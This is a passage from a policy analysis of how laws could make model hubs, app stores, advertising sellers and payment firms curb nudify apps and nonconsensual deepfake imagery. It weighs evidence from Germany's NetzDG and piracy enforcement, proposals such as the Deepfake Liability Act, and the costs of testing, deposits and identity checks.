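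Two studies found that hateful posts declined after Germany's law took effect. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared tweets from followers of far-right parties in Germany with those in Austria, which did not yet have such a law. German tweets about migration and religion became less hateful, while tweets on other subjects did not change. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) also examined violence. Crimes against refugees fell by about 1% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between towns) of far-right social media use. The effect is modest, but studies of moderation rarely find any change offline.

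The platforms' early reports do not show the mass over-removal that critics had expected the fines to cause. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items people reported under the law, and Twitter removed about 11%.

*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, had a more worrying result. Its legal experts examined comments deleted from German pages on Facebook and YouTube and judged about 99% of them lawful. But platforms forbid many things that the law allows, such as spam and ordinary insults, and page owners delete comments too. Without a similar sample from before 2018, the study cannot show how many of these deletions NetzDG caused. The studies of tweets found little change outside the targeted subjects, which is some evidence against a large general effect, but neither assessed the legality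 of individual deletions.

A duty that starts with a complaint gives a host a reason to make complaining difficult. Facebook reduced its burden under NetzDG by making the legal complaint form hard to find and directing users to its ordinary reporting tool. In the first half of 2018, people reported only 1,704 posts to Facebook under the law, while YouTube and Twitter each received more than 200,000 reports. Facebook left most complaints made through the ordinary tool out of its official figures, and German authorities fined it €2 million in 2019 for incomplete reporting.

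The evidence is least certain on whether hateful posts moved to other platforms. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that use of the moderated platforms rose, which suggests that the law did not drive people away in general. But the measures of hateful posts come from Twitter, so posts that moved to the messaging service Telegram would look like a reduction. Germany did not fine Telegram under the law until 2022.

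### From posts to tools

The piracy results probably carry over fairly well to adapters that copy one person's face, because such an adapter, like a pirated film, is a single file that people can easily upload again. Civitai's ban resembles the closure of one popular site. The British evidence suggests that the same ban at several hubs, with a shared list of fingerprints, would have achieved much more than Civitai could alone.

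Nudify apps are more like Backpage. Each one needs servers, a way to take payment and new customers, so its operator loses more when a host removes it than an uploader loses when a hub deletes a file. But operators can move abroad, as the sellers of sexual advertisements did, and a store that removes an app can no longer see the developer's account and payment details.

The sales figures in the piracy studies should be applied to NCII with more caution, because they count people who switched to a legal version, while what matters for NCII is how many people gave up altogether. Some people in Britain did give up, but someone who wants a picture of a particular person may be more persistent than someone who is happy to watch any film.

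Error rates from content hosting are the hardest finding to apply to model hosting. If a host wrongly deletes one song in every 25, the loss is spread over many small mistakes. Suppose instead that a hub removes 100 image tools, and four of them are general editors with 50,000 lawful users each (invented figures). The error rate is still 4%, but 200,000 people lose a tool they used lawfully. The closest precedent is Craigslist, which shut down a whole service because it could not cheaply separate lawful uses from unlawful ones.

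Copyright notices and NetzDG complaints also depend on somebody seeing the offending material and knowing where it came from. Record companies pay people to look for copied music, and anyone who reads a hateful post can see it. But victims of NCII often don't know which tool to report. In 2026, most of the named apps that Apple and Google removed came from lists compiled by one non-profit, a few news outlets and one city attorney's office.

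## Proposals to make hosts bear more of the cost

A host polices misuse when *pF* + *R* ≥ *C* + *V*. Reformers can raise the expected penalty (*pF*), remove the revenue a host would lose by policing (*V*), or lower the cost of finding abusive tools (*C*). Some proposals instead use the host to reach the people who make the tools. A good way to test any proposal is to ask how it would affect a general image editor that most people use for holiday photographs and a few use to make fake nude images of women.

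### Immunity that depends on reasonable care

In the United States, the expected penalty is small mainly because of the immunity Section 230 gives hosts. Danielle Citron, a law professor and vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, has argued with several co-authors for limiting that immunity to hosts that take reasonable care. Representatives Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, put the idea into a bill in December 2025. Asked whether platforms do enough to protect women and girls, Maloy said "they don't have any reason to do enough", according to KSL's *Maloy's bipartisan bill aims to curb nonconsensual deepfake pornography*.

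The *Deepfake Liability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let a host keep its immunity only while it ran a "reasonable process" against cyberstalking and nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). At its own expense, the host would have to prevent abuse "to the extent practicable", remove reported images within 48 hours, preserve data that victims need in court, and block anything a court had found unlawful. In an endorsement published by Representative Auchincloss's office (2025), Citron calls this a "well-defined duty of care", although the bill leaves much of the definition to the FTC, which could add requirements.

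The penalty for lacking a reasonable process could be very large. As drafted, the bill does not clearly limit the loss of immunity to claims about cyberstalking and intimate images, so a social platform without such a process might also face suits over defamatory posts or scam advertisements. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the host broke some other law, such as California's AB 621. But for a company like Meta, the number of possible claims would make *F* far larger than the sums estimated earlier.

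The bill addresses images better than the tools used to make them. Its 48-hour removal duty covers pictures and posts, and the bill exempts data storage services, so a hub could argue that it need not remove an adapter. But the duty to prevent abuse covers making sexual fakes without consent as well as sharing them. A hub that ran a general image editor would therefore probably have to filter requests, and could then keep offering the editor.

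The bill risks over-removal because it keeps the Take It Down Act's one-sided protection for hosts that remove lawful images in good faith. Deseret News' *Reps Maloy and Auchincloss introduce Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) reports that critics have warned of overreach. Reason Foundation's *California can protect against defamatory deepfakes without chilling speech* objects to a similar 48-hour rule in a California bill on digital replicas. It predicts that cautious hosts will delete satire even though that bill exempts it, and that small and open-source services may struggle with the cost.

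The federal bill addresses part of this objection. Anyone who requests a removal must state under penalty of perjury that they are the person concerned or act for that person, and the duty does not cover matters of public concern. But the bill does not exempt small or non-profit hubs. The words "reasonable" and "practicable" could permit a lower standard for hubs run by volunteers, though the volunteers would need a lawyer to work out what that standard is. The FTC could largely solve this by publishing a short list of sufficient steps for small hosts.

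The Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, lists no action on the Deepfake Liability Act since its introduction. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would spare a victim from proving that the host was careless. Support comes mainly from economic models such as Hua and Spier's, in which a host should often pay for part of the harm when makers cannot.

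A duty of care gives a hub more reason to keep the image editor from the earlier example than strict liability does. The editor brings the hub $1,000 a year and carries a 2% chance of a $100,000 claim. Suppose a filter costs $300 a year and halves that chance (these figures are also invented). If the filter satisfies the duty of care, the hub earns $700 a year and keeps the editor. Under strict liability, the hub would still expect to pay $1,000 a year in claims even with the filter, so it would lose $300 a year and would delete the editor.

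If the filter instead cut the chance to 0.2%, the hub would keep the editor under either rule. The case for strict liability therefore depends a good deal on how well filters work, and there is little evidence on that because so few hosted demos have them.

### Liability for promotion and commission

On 19 May 2026, a coalition of 55 American civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. In its letter, which EPIC (2026) quotes, the coalition accuses their app stores of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic". UltraViolet Action led the coalition, and Sherman writes that it has since sent the attorneys general a second letter from more than 12,000 people. She also wants state and federal legislators to act.

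Liability for promoting abusive apps would work differently from liability for profiting from them. If a store were liable for the banned apps it promoted, it would have to test an app before selling ads for it in search results. The tests would cost little, and the store could recover the expense through its advertising prices. The rule would also sensibly let a store advertise an image editor to people who want to crop a photograph, while making it liable for putting the same editor first when people search for a way to undress somebody.

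Liability for taking a commission would not distinguish between the two kinds of customer, because the store takes the same percentage from both. It would also give the store a reason to let makers collect payments on their own websites, where the store earns nothing and sees less.

The Deepfake Liability Act includes a form of liability for promotion. It would treat a company as a creator of content, and so deny it immunity, if the company helped create the content through "solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model". A site that ran bounties for models of real people, as Civitai did, would be easier to sue, and SpaceX would find it very hard to claim immunity for Grok. How the law applies to a hosted demo would remain unclear, since the hub, the demo's author and the visitor all play some part in using the model.

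### Taking away the gain

AB 621 already lets a victim who wins her case recover the defendant's gains. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) proposes a similar remedy against companies that develop and deploy generative AI. A victim could claim the company's profits instead of compensation, which would help when her losses are hard to prove.

They suggest two ways to calculate the amount. A court could take either what the company saved by leaving out safeguards or everything it earned from the unsafe product. If a legislature applied the idea to app stores, the two amounts could differ greatly for a general image editor. Customers had spent an average of $29 million in each app in the October audit, which would give a store about $8.7 million in commission. Skipping a $100 monthly test would have saved the store $1,200 a year.

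Making a host forfeit only what it saved by not policing an app would not change its behavior, while making it forfeit its whole commission would take money that came mostly from lawful customers. A fair amount is somewhere in between, but to set it, a court would have to estimate how many customers paid to make fake nude images of people, and usually only the app's maker has records of their requests.

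Forfeiture is also a weak deterrent by itself. A store that earns $360,000 from a nudify app, the average estimated earlier, and has a one in four chance of losing it can still expect to keep $270,000. Even if forfeiture were certain, the store would be no worse off than if it had rejected the app. To give the store a reason to look for these apps, the law would have to require it to pay a multiple of the gain or add a fine. A hub that offers free downloads has almost no earnings to forfeit.

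### Making abuse cheaper to find

AI Forensics wants hosts to test tools automatically, and its prototype shows that this is feasible for hosted demos. A host could run the test when somebody uploads a tool and again after each update. For apps, the test would have to imitate an ordinary customer, including one who arrives from an advertisement, or it would miss some of the disguised apps. The host would pay for the testing, though several small or non-profit hubs could share one service.

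If the image editor failed the test, the host could give its developer a deadline to add a filter and then retest it. Honest developers might welcome this. The model creators Kang and colleagues interviewed said they lacked a clear way to verify that a model was safe.

If a tool fails a test, the host then knows about the problem, which can end its safe harbour in Europe. Lawmakers who want hosts to test should therefore protect those that act promptly on the results. Testing directly whether a tool makes CSAM is also legally difficult, because a tool that failed the test would produce some.

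Some researchers have good reasons to share models that would fail, such as helping to build software that detects fake nudes. Deleting those models would harm open research and do little for victims. A hub could instead limit access to people who identify themselves and explain what they want the model for. Gorwa and Veale describe restricted access as a practice hubs have already developed.

Shared lists of banned developers would save hosts from each discovering the same developer separately. Meta says it already shares the web addresses of nudify services through Lantern, an information-sharing network run by the industry group Tech Coalition. But one company's mistake could shut an honest developer out of every store. This risk would be smaller if a listing led to a new inspection instead of an automatic ban, and if the developer of a general-purpose editor could not be listed merely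 because some customers had misused it.

Outside auditors could check whether hosts take these steps. The DSA already makes very large platforms pay for audits, and other countries could require the same. An auditor with access to a store's records could see how many apps it removed before anyone reported them, and how often it made the developers of general editors add filters. A full annual audit would be expensive for a small hub, so giving approved researchers access to its records might make more sense.

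### What US senators asked in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple, Google and Meta. They asked Apple and Google how their app stores vet AI image tools and enforce age limits, and warned that the stores may be profiting from the apps, according to *Apple responds to U.S. senators over 'nudify' apps on the App Store* (MacDailyNews, 2026). They also doubted the stores' ability to "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval", as quoted in *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (Senator Wyden's office, 2026).

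The letter to Meta published by Senator Wyden's office (2026) cites a UNICEF report that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said they had been victims of nudification in the past year. The senators asked Meta how many ads for such services it had rejected or removed each year since 2022, and how many of those it had acted on without an outside report. They also asked whether Meta's reviewers examine features that appear only after installation or payment, and what the company had shared through Lantern since March 2025.

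The senators also point out that Meta told WIRED it had identified just over 3,000 advertisements linked to the disguised apps' domains, while AI Forensics matched more than 84,000 to the same network. The counts may measure different things, because AI Forensics matched advertisements partly by their wording. But if Meta searched only for the domains that WIRED supplied, it probably missed advertisers who had moved to new ones.

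The companies have until 9 December to answer. Apple has said publicly that it removed 28 of the apps covered by the October audit before it received the report, and that the researchers used older software without its latest parental controls. The older software might explain why a child's account could reach the apps, but not why they were in the store.

The most useful answer would be figures on the abuse each company found for itself, because outsiders struggle to tell whether a host searches for abuse or waits for reports. *Letter to Google re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, asks Google a similar question about nudify apps that use its sign-in system. That system also works on websites outside the app stores, so Google could use it to hinder makers whose apps it never listed.

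None of these letters requires companies to act, but Sherman notes that Democrats will soon have a Senate majority, which would allow them to hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

In January, the same senators asked both stores to remove X and Grok until Elon Musk addressed the abuse, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office. Temporary removal suits a general image editor better than a permanent ban, because the developer can get the app restored by adding a filter that works. Lawful users still lose the tool until then.

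### Reaching the makers through the host

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want companies to make every sexual deepfake traceable to its creator, for example by requiring registered accounts or recording internet addresses. They note that the video company Synthesia already keeps a record of every video made with its system. Hosts could impose similar identity checks on people who upload tools or buy advertisements. The host would pay for the checks, and uploaders would give up some privacy.

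Strict identity checks could drive uploaders from public hubs to private groups or to hubs abroad. Twelve of the 19 creators in Kang and colleagues' study shared models in private Discord groups, and six of them shared models nowhere else. A hub could drive fewer uploaders away by checking identities only when someone uploads a model of an identifiable person. Most researchers, and the developers of general image editors, could then upload as before. But the check would still apply to someone who uploads a model to mock an authoritarian leader, who would have good reason to stay anonymous.

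Hosts could also require a deposit, similar to Hua and Spier's bond or the compulsory insurance that Shavell considers. Suppose a hub held a $20 deposit for each model of a real person and kept it if that person had not consented. The most active account in *Deepfakes on Demand*, with 975 models, would have needed to deposit $19,500, and half of the uploaders would have needed $20. These models earned about four cents each in tips, so even $20 is a lot to risk.

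A deposit on every upload would probably drive away many people who share harmless models, because they earn little from them. Deposits fit app stores better, because developers there already pay fees and often expect an income. The rules could let the maker of a general image editor keep its deposit unless it failed to improve its filter after a warning. Insurance might have a similar effect, since an insurer would charge careless developers more and would probably refuse to cover an app sold for undressing people in photos.

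*Deepfakes on Demand* recommends that hubs require evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. Uploaders would have to obtain the evidence, and hubs would have to check it. This would cover most celebrity adapters but not image-editing models, which depict nobody in particular until a user supplies a photograph. People can also fake consent, as Consumer Reports did in its test of voice-cloning products. A rule without exceptions would remove satire of politicians who would never consent to it. An exception for non-sexual models of public figures would allow adapters that users can combine with adult models.

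The same study suggests banning the small group of people who create most of these models. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded celebrity models, 1,407 uploaded more than one, and those accounts supplied 96% of the total. Even a small hub could review that many accounts by hand, but it would need identity checks to stop a banned uploader from opening a new account.

### Duties on payment firms

In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to leading technology and financial companies calling for decisive action against non-consensual exploitative material, according to Sherman. A legal duty would go further by requiring payment firms to stop serving businesses that sell abusive tools. These firms would pass the cost of complying on to merchants, and a host would have to satisfy its payment firm to keep accepting cards.

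Civitai's ban on models of real people shows how effective pressure from payment firms can be, but these firms are badly placed to deal with a general image editor. They see the merchant's sales but not its customers' pictures, so dropping the whole site is easier for them than judging whether its filter is good enough.

Private firms would also decide which lawful material people can sell. This objection applies to hosts too, but it is stronger for payment firms because there are few of them and a merchant they reject may have no alternative. Lawmakers could limit the duty to businesses that a court or prosecutor has identified, and give those businesses time to reply and a right of appeal.

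### The case for pursuing users and makers instead

There is a good case for suing users and leaving hosts alone. The user chooses the victim, supplies her photograph and could easily avoid all the harm. Suing him doesn't affect people who use the same image editor lawfully, and a court decides what is illegal after hearing both sides. Small hubs face no new expense, and researchers lose no models. The user also remains liable whichever tool he uses, whereas a rule for hosts may stop working when he finds another host.

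Bloomberg Government's *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns* argues similarly for a bill that would let victims sue the creator or possessor of a sexual deepfake, with damages starting at $150,000. The commentary praises the bill for preserving Section 230 and sparing platforms the cost of detection programmes. The people who use a model can also be easier to find than those who made it, since a schoolgirl may learn which classmate created the picture.

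Many victims never learn that a picture of them exists, or who made it. If one user in a thousand (an invented figure) had to pay damages of $150,000, the expected penalty would be $150 for a user who could pay in full and 50 cents for a teenager who had only $500.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue against relying on lawsuits against users for much the same reason, and would hold makers liable instead. They argue that an image generator without basic safeguards has a defective design, and that its maker owes a duty of care to the women and girls whom users will foreseeably abuse with it. They compare the maker to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground. A maker could avoid liability by ensuring that sexual images are traceable and do not show identifiable people. Harmless uses would face a lower standard, so the proposal is fairly lenient toward general image editors.

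They acknowledge that courts may blame the user alone, or hesitate to compensate emotional harm without physical injury. A more serious difficulty is that the proposal works best against large developers with money. It would do little about an anonymous app maker abroad, or an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The paper's objection to suing platforms is mainly that Section 230 prevents it, and Congress could change that law. The paper's proposal also covers companies that deploy generative AI, so it might apply to Civitai when the company generates pictures on its own site.

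### Different rules for hubs, stores and advertising sellers

| | Model hub | App store | Advertising seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host can check | Names and files, and every request to a demo it runs | The app, its developer and its payments | The advertisement, its link and the payer |
| Duty that fits best | Consent for models of named people, and filters on demos | Repeated tests, and no promotion for abusive searches | Identity checks for sellers of AI image apps |
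| Income to forfeit | Very little | Commission and search advertising | Advertising fees |
| A general image editor | Keep the file and filter the demo | Keep the app if its developer adds a filter | Accept advertisements that do not offer undressing |
| Main risk | Small hubs close, or uploaders leave | Honest developers wait longer for approval | Small advertisers cannot prove who they are |

Heavy liability is especially unsuitable for a hub that only stores files, because the hub would probably delete anything doubtful. But it can check models named after real people and compare uploads with the fingerprints of files that other hubs have removed. A duty to filter demos is reasonable even for a small hub, because if it can't afford a filter, it can stop running the demo and still offer the model for download.

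An app store can afford to do more. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 of its apps edited pictures of people and each automatic test cost $5. Testing them all every month would cost $1.2 million a year, about 3% of the $36 million in lifetime commission estimated earlier for nudify-capable apps. Displacement is also a weaker objection for app stores than for hubs, because app makers rely on the stores for customers.

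A company that sells advertising often has the clearest evidence of what an app is for, but checking every advertiser's identity would cost Meta billions of dollars more than the fines it expected. A rule could instead require identity checks only for advertisers of AI image and video apps. If they made up 1% of Meta's advertisers, the checks might cost about $20 million instead of $2 billion. Some advertisers would lie about their products, but Meta could compare their descriptions with the pictures in their ads.

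Taiwan's verification rule moved scam advertisements to other countries, so such a rule would work better if several countries adopted it together. Resellers could also lose their commission when their clients break the rules. This would put pressure on the companies that deal directly with those advertisers, without forcing Meta to give up the resellers' honest clients.
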